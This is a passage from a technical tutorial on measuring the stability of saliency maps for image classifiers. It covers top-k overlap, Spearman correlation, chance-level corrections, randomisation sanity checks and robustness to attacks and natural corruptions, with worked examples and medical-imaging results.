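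For the flower, spreading out the pixels alone raised the overlap from 0.14 to 0.22. Adding the tolerance raised recall to 0.87 with $w = 1$ and to 0.95 with $w = 2$. The effect was also large for random noise on ImageNet, where Kamath and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one, meaning a network trained on inputs perturbed to raise its loss:

| Network | Map | Top-k overlap | With tolerance, $w = 3$ | With tolerance and spacing |
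|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary | Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Adversarially trained | Simple gradient | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Adversarially trained | Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The adversarially trained network has less stable maps when stability is measured by ordinary overlap. With the tolerance, the gap between the networks becomes small for simple gradients and reverses for Integrated Gradients. Allowing shifts of three pixels can therefore change which network appears more stable.

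Raising the tolerance $w$ never lowers the score, whatever the maps look like, and the expanded sets soon cover much of the image. At $w = 3$, each top pixel becomes a square of 49 pixels, so 1,000 scattered pixels can cover up to 49,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 map. Spacing increases the coverage because it keeps the selected pixels apart, which limits how much their squares overlap. With $k = 1000$ and $w = 2$ for both the spacing and the tolerance, each selected pixel has a separate 3 by 3 block, so the expanded set always covers more than half of a 128 by 128 flower photograph. A second set scattered at random would then score above 0.5 on average, compared with about 0.06 for ordinary overlap. A score of 0.95 is still well above 0.5, but it is much less impressive than a comparison with 0.14 suggests.

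Precision alone can also miss a large change. Suppose the top 100 pixels of the original map form a 10-by-10 square. After the change, 16 top pixels are spread evenly over that square and the other 84 are in a distant corner. With $w = 1$, every original pixel has a new one nearby, so precision is 1, but recall is 0.16. One should therefore report both scores, together with ordinary overlap and the value of $w$.

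In a survey, Kamath and colleagues also showed people a flower with two maps, one from the original image and one from a changed copy. They counted 70 percent of the answers as agreeing with the tolerant score and 30 percent with ordinary overlap. This is weak evidence for the tolerant score, because the 70 percent includes people who said that both maps suited the image but looked different, and people who preferred the map of the changed image, and neither answer means that the maps were similar.

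It is also unclear how low an attack can push the tolerant scores. When Kamath and colleagues rewrote the attack to target their own precision score, it lowered that score less than the original attack did. They conclude that an effective attack may need fundamentally different ideas. Until someone finds such an attack, a high tolerant score shows only that the map withstood an attack designed for a different objective.

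### Spearman rank correlation

Top-k overlap ignores the order of the pixels within the top set and everything outside it. Spearman rank correlation uses the whole ranking. One replaces each score by its rank among the $N$ pixels and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$, this simplifies to

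$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}$$

Spearman correlation is 1 for identical rankings, close to 0 for unrelated ones and $-1$ for opposite ones. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), a paper about models that predict where people look, points out that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves Spearman correlation unchanged. Brightening the dark parts of a map therefore doesn't affect the correlation, but taking absolute values does because it changes the order.

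The trouble is that each pixel counts as one rank, whether its score is large or practically zero. Most pixels in a typical saliency map have scores near zero, and tiny differences decide their order. Two examples with 50,000 pixels show how much this matters:

- Two maps have the same top 500 pixels in the same order, but the other 49,500 are in unrelated orders. Top-500 overlap is 1, and Spearman correlation is about 0.03.
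- Two maps rank the pixels identically, except that the top 500 trade places with 500 from the middle of the ranking. Each of these 1,000 pixels moves by 25,000 ranks. Top-500 overlap is 0, and Spearman correlation is 0.97.

Spearman correlation thus mostly measures agreement about the background. It is a poor substitute for top-k overlap but can be informative alongside it, since a high correlation with a low overlap means that the maps agree in general but not on their peaks.

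Kamath and colleagues also have a tolerant version of this measure. Before ranking, they replace each score with the average over a square of $2w + 1$ by $2w + 1$ pixels. This reduces the influence of random differences between neighbouring pixels, but it smooths the maps, so it can make them more alike for the same reason that SmoothGrad does. Binder and colleagues show that noise pulls Spearman correlation towards zero, as it does SSIM, so a grainy method tends to score lower than a smooth one.

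Two details of the computation can change the result. Tied pixels should receive the average of the ranks they occupy, as in *Where electrons conduct and where to change it*. Otherwise the sorting program may put the zeros of both maps in the same order and create false agreement. Negative correlations should stay negative. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), a study of text classifiers, sets them to zero so that they do not lower the average. But correlations of 0.2 and $-0.2$ then average 0.1 instead of 0, so unrelated explanations appear slightly similar.

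### Can the top pixels be told apart?

If the pixels ranked 400th to 600th have almost the same score, a tiny disturbance will change which of them are in the top 500. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose checking the ranking within a single explanation first. They are concerned with methods that use random sampling and so give different scores on each run. SmoothGrad is such a method, because it draws new noise for every map. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found that changing only the random seed of an explanation method could change its explanation of an image classifier.

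Their check goes as follows. One runs the method many times on the same input and the same model, 50 times in their experiments, and estimates a probability distribution $p_i$ for the score of each feature $i$. One then ranks the features by their mean scores and measures how far the distributions of two features are separated:

$$d(p_i, p_j) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p_i(t), p_j(t))\, dt}{\int \max(p_i(t), p_j(t))\, dt}$$

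The fraction is IoU applied to the areas under two curves. The distance $d$, which they call attribution separability, is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which every pair among the top $k$ features has a distance of at least $l$. They set $l$ to 0.9. (Their explanation in words mentions only pairs with consecutive ranks, while the formal definition covers all pairs, so a report should state which it used.)

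For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, Conti and colleagues derive

$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Setting $d = 0.9$ gives $\Phi(z) = 0.909$ and $\Delta = 2.67\sigma$. Two features therefore count as distinguishable when their mean scores are at least 2.67 standard deviations apart.

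Suppose three pixels have mean scores of 10, 6 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first two are 4 apart and pass, but the second and third are only 1 apart and fail, so the map is 2-stable. This means that the first pixel reliably outranks the second, but not that these two are reliably the top two, because the second and third often change places.

Conti and colleagues also define a group version of the check, which is more relevant to top-k overlap. It requires every feature in the top $k$ to be distinguishable from every feature outside it. The map in the example passes at $k = 1$ and fails at $k = 2$. The group version is also much easier to satisfy for images. Ordering 500 pixels reliably would require their mean scores to span more than 1,300 standard deviations. If all pixels have the same standard deviation, separating those 500 from the rest requires only a large enough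 gap after the 500th pixel.

This gives a reason to prefer one $k$ over another. Conti and colleagues tested the group version on LIME, a method that estimates importance from a model's outputs on randomly altered inputs. On a data set about customers who leave a company, the top six features were separable from the rest in about 60 percent of cases and the top four in about 30 percent, so $k = 6$ was a more reliable cutoff than $k = 4$.

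All of their experiments use tabular data rather than images, so the results may not hold for pixels. The check is also uninformative for methods without randomness. The simple gradient and Grad-CAM normally give identical scores every time, so any two pixels with different scores would pass. Even SHAP, another sampling method, had perfect separability on two of the four data sets because its scores hardly varied between runs. One could instead treat the maps of separately trained networks as the repeated runs, which would show whether the top pixels remain distinguishable after retraining. Even a stable ranking may not be faithful, as Conti and colleagues note.

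## Chance levels and controls for reading a score

A similarity score means little without its chance level, the score to expect from two unrelated maps. Apicella and colleagues set $k$ at between 5 and 25 percent of the features. At 5 percent, two unrelated maps would share 0.05 of their top features on average, so an overlap of 0.30 is six times the chance level. At 25 percent, they would share 0.25, so the same overlap is barely above chance.

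### The chance level of top-k overlap

Suppose that two maps each pick their top $k$ out of $d$ pixels at random. Any pixel in the first set is also in the second with probability $k/d$. The first set has $k$ pixels, so the expected number of shared pixels is

$$E\,|A \cap B| = k \cdot \frac{k}{d} = \frac{k^2}{d}$$

Dividing by $k$ gives an expected overlap of $k/d$, whatever the size of $d$.

A 224 by 224 map has $d = 50{,}176$ pixels, so two random sets of $k = 500$ pixels share $250{,}000/50{,}176 = 4.98$ pixels on average. That is an overlap of about 0.01 and an IoU of $0.01/1.99 = 0.005$. The number of shared pixels has a standard deviation of 2.2, and about one pair of sets in 200 would share 12 pixels or more.

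The same $k$ has a different chance level on maps of different sizes. It is 0.002 for the top 100 pixels of a 224 by 224 map and 0.10 for the top 100 pixels of a 32 by 32 map. One way to put such scores on a common scale is

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance level}}{1 - \text{chance level}}$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical maps. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, note that the adjusted Rand index, a measure of agreement between two groupings, uses this correction, but that it isn't standard in medical imaging. It is safer than dividing by the chance level. An overlap of 1 at $k = 25$ percent is four times chance, and so is an overlap of 0.04 at $k = 1$ percent, but the corrected scores are 1 and 0.03.

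The formula $k/d$ assumes that every pixel is equally likely to be in the top $k$. If pixel $i$ is in the top $k$ with probability $p_i$ in the first map and $q_i$ in the second, two unrelated maps share $\sum_i p_i q_i$ pixels on average. This sum is larger than $k^2/d$ when the same pixels are more likely to be in the top $k$ of both maps. For example, if the top 500 pixels always lie in the central quarter of the image, at random positions within it, the expected number of shared pixels is 20 instead of 5.

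Coarse grids have a similar effect. Suppose a Grad-CAM map peaks in a random cell of a 7 by 7 grid, and its top 500 pixels always fill the same patch in the middle of that cell. Two unrelated maps then peak in the same cell one time in 49, so they share about 10 of their top 500 pixels on average.

### Ye and Farnia's scores compared with chance

Ye and Farnia compared saliency maps from six pairs of ImageNet networks. The table gives the mean SSIM, then the mean IoU of the top 500 pixels, both before smoothing, which raises most of the scores. Grad-CAM++ is a later variant of Grad-CAM, Swin-T is a transformer, and ConvNeXt-T is a recent convolutional network.

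| Networks compared | Simple gradient | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, separate training data | 0.163 / 0.061 | 0.270 / 0.085 | 0.872 / 0.110 | 0.874 / 0.127 |
| Two ResNet50s, different training recipes | 0.150 / 0.050 | 0.259 / 0.072 | 0.729 / 0.070 | 0.725 / 0.047 |
| ResNet34 and ResNet50 | 0.141 / 0.053 | 0.249 / 0.064 | – | – |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | 0.095 / 0.025 | 0.172 / 0.031 | – | – |
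| ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T | 0.102 / 0.035 | 0.208 / 0.041 | – | – |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 / 0.047 | 0.268 / 0.053 | – | – |

Every IoU in the table is at least five times the chance level of 0.005. For the two ResNet50s trained on separate data, the simple gradients share about 57 of their top 500 pixels and the Grad-CAM maps share about 99. These overlaps are about eleven and twenty times the 5 pixels expected by chance, but most of the top pixels still differ.

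The gap between Grad-CAM and the simple gradient looks much larger in SSIM than in shared pixels. Grad-CAM's SSIM is more than five times as high, while its number of shared pixels is less than twice as high. With different training recipes, the order of the methods also depends on the measure. Grad-CAM++ has an SSIM of 0.725 against 0.150 for the simple gradient, but a slightly lower IoU.

SSIM has a different chance level for each method, which probably explains much of the difference between their scores. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports a mean SSIM of 0.0003 between simple gradients and random Gaussian noise on 50 ImageNet images. A score of 0.163 is therefore well above chance for a grainy map. But Grad-CAM maps are smooth, and two smooth maps can have a high SSIM even when they highlight different parts of the image.

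The formula for unrelated windows from the section on SSIM shows how large this effect can be. Take two 7 by 7 grids enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, so that each cell is 32 pixels wide. Suppose that neighbouring cells differ by 0.3, and that one map gets brighter to the right while the other gets brighter towards the bottom. Their covariance is zero. With the original SSIM window, the variance in each map is only $(0.3/32 \times 1.5)^2 = 0.0002$, so where the means are equal,

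$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{0.0009}{0.0002 + 0.0002 + 0.0009} \approx 0.69$$

The SSIM formula gives 0.01 for two unrelated grainy windows with a standard deviation of 0.2. Blank windows raise the SSIM of Grad-CAM maps further. IoU excludes these flat areas because it compares only the top 1 percent of pixels.

Ye and Farnia's table doesn't give the SSIM between unrelated Grad-CAM maps, which is needed to interpret Grad-CAM's score of 0.872. If unrelated maps scored 0.70, the corrected score would be 0.57, much better than the simple gradient's 0.16. If they scored 0.85, the corrected score would be 0.15, and the two methods would be about equally stable by this measure.

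### Maps of different images

The most direct way to measure the chance level is to compare maps of different images. Each comparison pairs the first network's map of one image with the second network's map of another, and this is repeated for many random pairs. These pairs have the same texture as the real ones and go through the same rescaling, enlargement and scoring, so their average score is the chance level.

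Han and Kim show why it is better to measure the chance level than to calculate it from areas. They studied networks that use ultrasound videos to estimate how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. They scored each saliency map by the share of its highlighted region that lay inside an expert's outline of the left ventricle. The usual chance level for this score is the share of the frame that the outline covers. Han and Kim instead scored random maps the same way as the real ones and found a chance level of 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles cover less of the frame. A score of 0.50 would therefore be 3.0 times chance for adults and 4.0 times chance for children.

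Different images can have similar maps because of centre bias. Research on where people look in pictures has dealt with this problem for years. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) says the bias probably arises mainly because photographers tend to place the most interesting object near the centre. A central blob that is the same for every picture predicts where people look reasonably well. Two classifiers' maps could also agree because of centre bias, even if neither map reveals anything specific to the image.

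In research on predicting where people look, the ordinary AUC is the probability that a map gives a higher score to a place where people looked than to a random place in the same image. The shuffled AUC corrects for centre bias by replacing the random places with places where people looked in other images. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* explains that a map marking only the centre then scores 0.5, which is chance.

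This kind of correction can go too far. The shuffled AUC can favour maps that avoid the centre, even though people look there. If two classifiers both rely on an object in the middle of the image, their agreement is real, but a comparison with other centred images counts part of it as chance. It is therefore best to report the raw and control scores side by side, so readers can see how much the correction removes.

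### Noise as large as the attack

The control for a map attack is random noise of the same size. The attack searches for the small change to the image that alters the map most, while the control changes the image by the same amount in a random direction. Suppose an attack reduces the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels from 1, the score for identical maps, to 0.25. If noise of the same size reduces it to 0.28, the search accounts for almost none of the drop, and the map is sensitive to any change of that size. Random noise alone did displace most of the top 1,000 pixels in the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues.

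The noise should match the attack in the norm that limits the attack, and preferably in both the L-infinity and L2 norms. If an L-infinity attack moves every value by the full budget $\epsilon$, the noise should also move every value by $\epsilon$, up or down at random. Noise drawn uniformly from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ stays within the same budget, but its L2 norm is about 58 percent as large, so the attack would look stronger than it is. For an L2 attack, Gaussian noise can be rescaled to the attack's L2 norm. The noisy images must also keep their predicted class, as the attacked ones do.

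### A network with random weights

Two maps may also be similar because both networks have the same architecture and receive the same image. To measure how much this matters, one can compare a trained network's map with the map from a copy that has random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses this comparison in its parameter-randomisation test, which randomises the weights layer by layer from the output down. A saliency method fails if its maps hardly change. For ImageNet, Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3 in 17 stages, and they also tested small networks on pictures of digits and clothes. The simple gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed. In one example, Guided Backpropagation gave almost indistinguishable maps of a skeletal X-ray for a trained network and a completely random one.

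A companion test shuffles the training labels instead of randomising the weights. The network can then only memorise the labels, so it predicts the shuffled label for more than 95 percent of the training images but does no better than guessing on new ones. The simple gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of a normally trained network, while Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit.

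Some of the verdicts depended on the similarity measure. For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation. With signed scores, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Surprisingly, Grad-CAM kept some of the highest SSIM scores throughout, close to those of the two methods that failed. A test based on SSIM alone might have failed Grad-CAM too, perhaps only because its maps are smooth.

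### Criticism of the randomisation test

Sundararajan and Taly found that the zeros that black pixels receive in any network explain most of the high correlation for Integrated Gradients on digits. If a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the other pixels have positive scores in unrelated orders, the expected Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{3z}{1 + z + z^2}$$

If two saliency maps are zero at the same pixels and have unrelated positive values elsewhere, their expected Spearman rank correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero. This fits the value above 0.8 that Sundararajan and Taly measured. When 80 percent of the pixels are zero, as in a typical digit image, the expected correlation is 0.98.

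After Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, randomising the output layer lowered the correlation of absolute scores to about 0.4, where it stayed. It fell no further because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel values, which are the same for the original and randomised networks. When they multiplied digit images by random vectors, the average correlation between the results was 0.424. The chance level for these maps is therefore 0.42, so a correlation of 0.4 is not evidence that the method ignores the weights.

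Binder and colleagues warn that noise gives grainy methods an advantage in the test. They also object that randomising from the output down leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. In a ResNet, skip connections copy activations past each randomised layer. When they randomised a layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful map should hardly change in that case, but it would get a worse result on the test for staying the same.

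Networks without skip connections have a milder form of this problem. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass stays unimportant whatever the upper layers do with their output. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3 percent chance of contributing more to a positive output.

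Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with a measure of faithfulness, in which they blurred the image patch by patch and recorded how the prediction changed. Guided Backpropagation did considerably better on this measure than the simple gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it did worse in the randomisation test. The blurring measure is also imperfect, because it creates images unlike those the network trained on. Binder and colleagues would use the randomisation test only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all.

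Even this pass-or-fail verdict can depend on the images. In an ordinary photograph, the object that determines the class often also has the sharpest edges, so a map of edges looks much like a map of important pixels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) separates the two by putting several objects in each image and training one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Both the simple gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this test, because their maps highlighted the object each network was trained to recognise and differed visibly from those of a random network.

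*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) agrees more closely with the original conclusion. It reports that every tested method that leaves the backward pass unmodified was sensitive to randomisation. However, its SSIM results are averages over only ten images.

### Attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the test. The first reduces the effect of noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison. It also randomises the network from the input up, which destroys the strong activations first. The SSIM of the gradient methods rose strongly as a result, so part of their earlier advantage came from noise. The largest gap between any two methods shrank only a little, from 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50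 to 0.46 for ResNet-18.

The second version needs no similarity measure. It sorts the scores of a map into bins, computes the entropy $H$ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when all the weights become random:

$$\frac{H_{\text{random}} - H_{\text{trained}}}{H_{\text{trained}}}$$

This version ranks Guided Backpropagation above the simple gradient, the reverse of the original result. But a histogram contains no information about position. If randomisation moved the only bright pixel in a map from one corner to another, the entropy would stay the same and the test would not detect the change. In some settings, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below random scores.

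Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each version of the test is by checking whether its results stay the same under minor disturbances and change under severe ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the entropy version averages 0.65 over their 16 settings, the noise-averaging version 0.62 and the original 0.61, so the repairs make only a small difference. The maps from every saliency method they tested changed to some degree with the weights, so all the methods pass the basic test.

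Scores in recent work still depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which uses the test as a complementary check on VGG16, reports scores of 0.188, 0.416 and 0.353 for the same saliency maps under three different measures.

### Stable maps that ignore the network

A stability study needs the comparison with random weights because a map that does not depend on the network can be perfectly stable. An edge detector, for instance, marks sharp changes in brightness using only the image. If its output $E(x)$ serves as the saliency map, then $M(x; \theta_1) = M(x; \theta_2) = E(x)$ for any two networks, so SSIM and top-k overlap are both 1 regardless of the seeds or training data. Input stability will usually be high too, because an invisible change to the image leaves most edges in place.

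Suppose the maps of two trained networks have an SSIM of 0.85. If the maps of a trained network and one with random weights score 0.83, nearly all the similarity between the trained networks' maps comes from the image, the architecture and the texture of the maps. If they score 0.10, most of that similarity comes from what the two trained networks have learned. This control should randomise every layer, since randomising only the top ones may leave the network's behaviour largely unchanged.

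A map can also point to a sensible place every time without showing what the network relies on. Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in their videos with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan. In 62 percent of cases for one of their two architectures, neither this nor replacing the region the map highlighted affected the estimate more than replacing a control region did. The maps in those cases still overlapped with the ventricle 3.39 times as much as expected by chance, close to the 3.55 for all cases.

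The table below gives the likely meaning of each combination of raw scores and the comparison to make next.

| SSIM | Top-k overlap | What it suggests | What to compare next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The maps agree both overall and on their peaks, or they ignore the network | A trained network with a random one |
| High | Low | The maps are smooth or mostly blank, and their peaks differ | Maps of different images |
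| Low | High | The peaks agree, but the background or the scaling differs | The same maps after clipping and rescaling |
| Low | Low | The maps disagree, or they are grainy and their bright dots have moved slightly | Overlap with a tolerance for small shifts, and its chance level |

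## Choosing which input changes to test

An input stability score depends on the image changes tested. Random noise shows how much a map typically changes. Natural corruption, such as JPEG compression or a lower X-ray dose, shows how much it changes under conditions that will occur in use. A worst-case search, or map attack, looks for the change within a set size limit that alters the map most.

### Typical changes and worst changes

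In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested the same networks with random changes and with a search, using 100 images from each of three data sets. A genetic algorithm searched within a set limit for the change that made the new map correlate least with the original without changing the predicted class. A second program estimated how often a random change within the same limit would keep the class but push the correlation below 0.4, their threshold for an inconsistent map.

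| Images | Lowest correlation found by the search | Chance that a random change gives an inconsistent map |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 2 in 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 8 in a billion |
| Faces | 0.08 | 4 in 10 billion |

The chances in the table correspond to the average logarithm over the 100 images, so single images can differ a lot. Judged by the search, the three networks are about equally fragile. Judged by random changes, the maps of faces are almost perfectly stable, while the maps of digits fail fairly often. (Huang and colleagues allowed larger changes to the digits, which probably explains part of the difference.)

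A small random test can miss even the failures on digits. If 2 percent of random changes give an inconsistent map, 50 noisy copies of an image will miss all of them 36 percent of the time, and 10 copies will miss them 82 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb, if $n$ random copies produce no bad map, the chance of a bad map is below $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. The largest change among random copies can be far smaller than the worst case. When Huang and colleagues gave random sampling and their search half a million images each, the largest mean squared difference between CIFAR-10 maps averaged 0.59 for random sampling and 42.4 for the search. *FRInGe* (2026) reports the largest change over 10 random draws and correctly calls it a sampled approximation rather than an exact bound.

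A search can prove that a map can change a lot by finding an image that makes it do so, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the map is stable. The search may have used too few steps, the wrong objective or uninformative gradients. Ruling out a large change requires a mathematical bound. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) derives one for the map as a whole, and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives guarantees for individual pixels, although they apply to a smoothed version of the map. The largest possible change lies between the largest change found by a search and the upper bound.

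Searches also take a lot of compute. They often need second-order gradients, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) points out, because the simple gradient is already a derivative and the search has to differentiate it again.

Natural corruptions suit a reader who doesn't expect an attacker. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration recommend choosing changes that matter in the clinic. Their example is a network that finds lesions in synthetic mammograms. When they varied the radiation dose and rotated the images, SSIM and IoU between the heatmaps fluctuated noticeably, although the network's accuracy stayed stable. They rotated each heatmap back before comparing it, because the map should turn with the image. One of their rotations was 50 degrees, which is not a slight change.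 A result for one corruption is also weak evidence about others.

### What has to stay fixed

Most tests require only that the predicted class stays the same. A network with two pixels and two classes shows why this may not be enough. Suppose the score of class A is

$$S_A = 20x_1 + 10x_2 + 190\max(0,\ x_2 - 0.5)$$

and the score of class B is always 20. For the image $(0.80, 0.495)$, $S_A$ is 20.95, so the network predicts A with a probability of 0.72. The simple gradient is $(20, 10)$. If both pixels become slightly brighter, to $(0.85, 0.505)$, the network still predicts A, but the gradient is now $(20, 200)$ and the second pixel is the most important one.

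The new map is correct because the score now responds ten times as strongly to the second pixel as to the first. The last term of the formula has become active, and the probability of A has risen to 0.95. A test that checks only whether the predicted class stayed the same would wrongly count the change in the map as instability.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that a map should change when the network's behaviour does. They therefore compare the change in the map with the change in something else. Relative input stability divides by the change in the image:

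$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{M(x) - M(x')}{M(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x - x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

Relative output stability divides by the change in the class scores, where $S(x)$ is the list of all the logits:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{M(x) - M(x')}{M(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|S(x) - S(x')\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

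The fractions inside the norms are computed pixel by pixel, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero in the outer fraction. The maximum is taken over nearby images $x'$ with the same predicted class. Lower values mean more stable maps, despite the names.

The table gives both ratios, computed with the L2 norm, for the brighter image and for another in which the first pixel gets darker instead.

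| Changed image | Score of A | Probability of A | Map | Input ratio | Output ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.505) | 23.00 | 0.95 | (20, 200) | 289 | 9.3 |
| (0.75, 0.505) | 21.00 | 0.73 | (20, 200) | 289 | 380 |

The input ratio is the same for both images, but the output ratio is far lower for the brighter image because its class score changed. The other image's map is just as accurate. The last term has switched on there too, but the darker first pixel cancels its effect on the score. So a network can give nearly the same scores for two images and still compute those scores differently. Agarwal and colleagues' third measure, relative representation stability, is meant for such cases and divides by the relative change in a hidden layer.

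All three measures have trouble with images. They divide the change in each pixel's score by its original score, so a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a change from 1 to 2, and an original score of zero makes the ratio undefined. Black pixels, whose value is zero, cause the same problem in the denominator of RIS. Agarwal and colleagues used tabular data in their experiments, with 100 records from each data set and 50 noisy copies of each record, so they also estimated the maximum from a sample. SmoothGrad was the most stable method on the representation and output measures.

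ROS also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing all the class scores in the example by ten leaves the predicted classes unchanged and the relative change in the map at 19, but raises the output ratio from 9.3 to 93. It is therefore risky to compare networks by ROS, as Bhusal and colleagues do when they report that adversarial training can worsen it.

### Is it the map or the network that is unstable?

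In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) take the argument about class scores further. Researchers studying adversarial robustness check whether a prediction holds for all images within a small distance of the original, and those testing saliency maps adopted the same neighbourhood. Kiourti and colleagues object that the network may process images differently even when they look alike to a person. A badly trained network reacts strongly to tiny changes and its maps change accordingly, so the test counts a weakness of the network against the map method.

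They found that uniform noise between $-0.05$ and 0.05 caused about half of the noisy copies of an image to be misclassified, and raising the limit to 0.06 increased this to 85 percent. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.04, only about 25 copies out of 1,000 kept the right class. Filtering out copies whose predicted class changed would leave only these few, which are an unrepresentative sample of the inputs near the original image.

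They propose to count two images as similar only if they are close and the network also gives them similar scores for the predicted class $y$:

$$|S_y(x) - S_y(x')| \le \delta, \qquad \|x - x'\|_2 \le \rho$$

Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average L2 distance between an image's saliency map and the maps of similar images. They generate those similar images by training a separate generative adversarial network on about 1,500 copies of each original. This takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

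Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a bad network on each of three data sets. For CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9 and 56.9 percent. An older sensitivity measure, based on nearby images, ranked Integrated Gradients last on the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the bad one. OSR ranked the saliency map methods in the same order on both networks, for all three data sets. They conclude that OSR measures the method independently of the network.

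That conclusion is too strong, because differences in scale could also produce the same ranking on both networks. OSR uses raw L2 distances, so halving every score in a map halves its OSR, and each method has its own typical scale. Repeating the experiment with maps rescaled to equal length would show whether scale explains the matching rankings.

The definition of similar images is also loose. The experiments set $\delta$ to 5, and a drop of 5 in one logit divides the odds of that class by 148 if the other scores stay the same. The other scores can also change. If the scores of two classes go from 10 and 2 to 10 and 9, the image still counts as similar, although the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.9997 to 0.73. The printed training loss falls to zero once the score has dropped by $\delta$ or more, so it pushes the generated images towards the edge of the permitted range and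 doesn't penalise those beyond it, although Kiourti and colleagues report that their images stayed within the limit.

It may be impossible to separate the method's effect on stability from the network's. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared maps of chest X-rays from an early and a late stage of training. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had more stable maps than DenseNet201, with an IoU of 0.777 against 0.699. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 had the more stable maps, with 0.690 against 0.643. These figures concern changes in the weights, not in the image, so they are only indirect evidence about input changes. Still, a doctor who relies on one network needs to know whether its maps are stable, and whether the method or the network causes any instability matters little for that purpose. The most useful part of Kiourti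 and colleagues' proposal is to record how far the class scores moved.

### Medical images under attack and under ordinary noise

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, shows how much the results depend on which input changes are tested. They tested four convolutional networks and four transformers on skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. They used ten map methods, eight for the convolutional networks and two for the transformers.

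The adversarial test used 100 random images per method. The attack lowered the scores of the original top pixels while keeping the predicted class, with an L-infinity budget of 2/255. The natural changes were lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise, applied to all the test images. The table shows mean SSIM between the original and new maps for one network, ResNet50, on skin lesions.

| Change | Accuracy | Simple gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
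|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

SmoothGrad has the highest SSIM under attack, but Grad-CAM++ has the highest under all three natural corruptions. Someone who tested only attacks would therefore recommend a different method from someone who tested only corruptions.

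SmoothGrad's score hardly varies between the rows, possibly because it draws new noise for every map. Two maps of the same image might therefore also score about 0.62. Running SmoothGrad twice on the unchanged image would test this.

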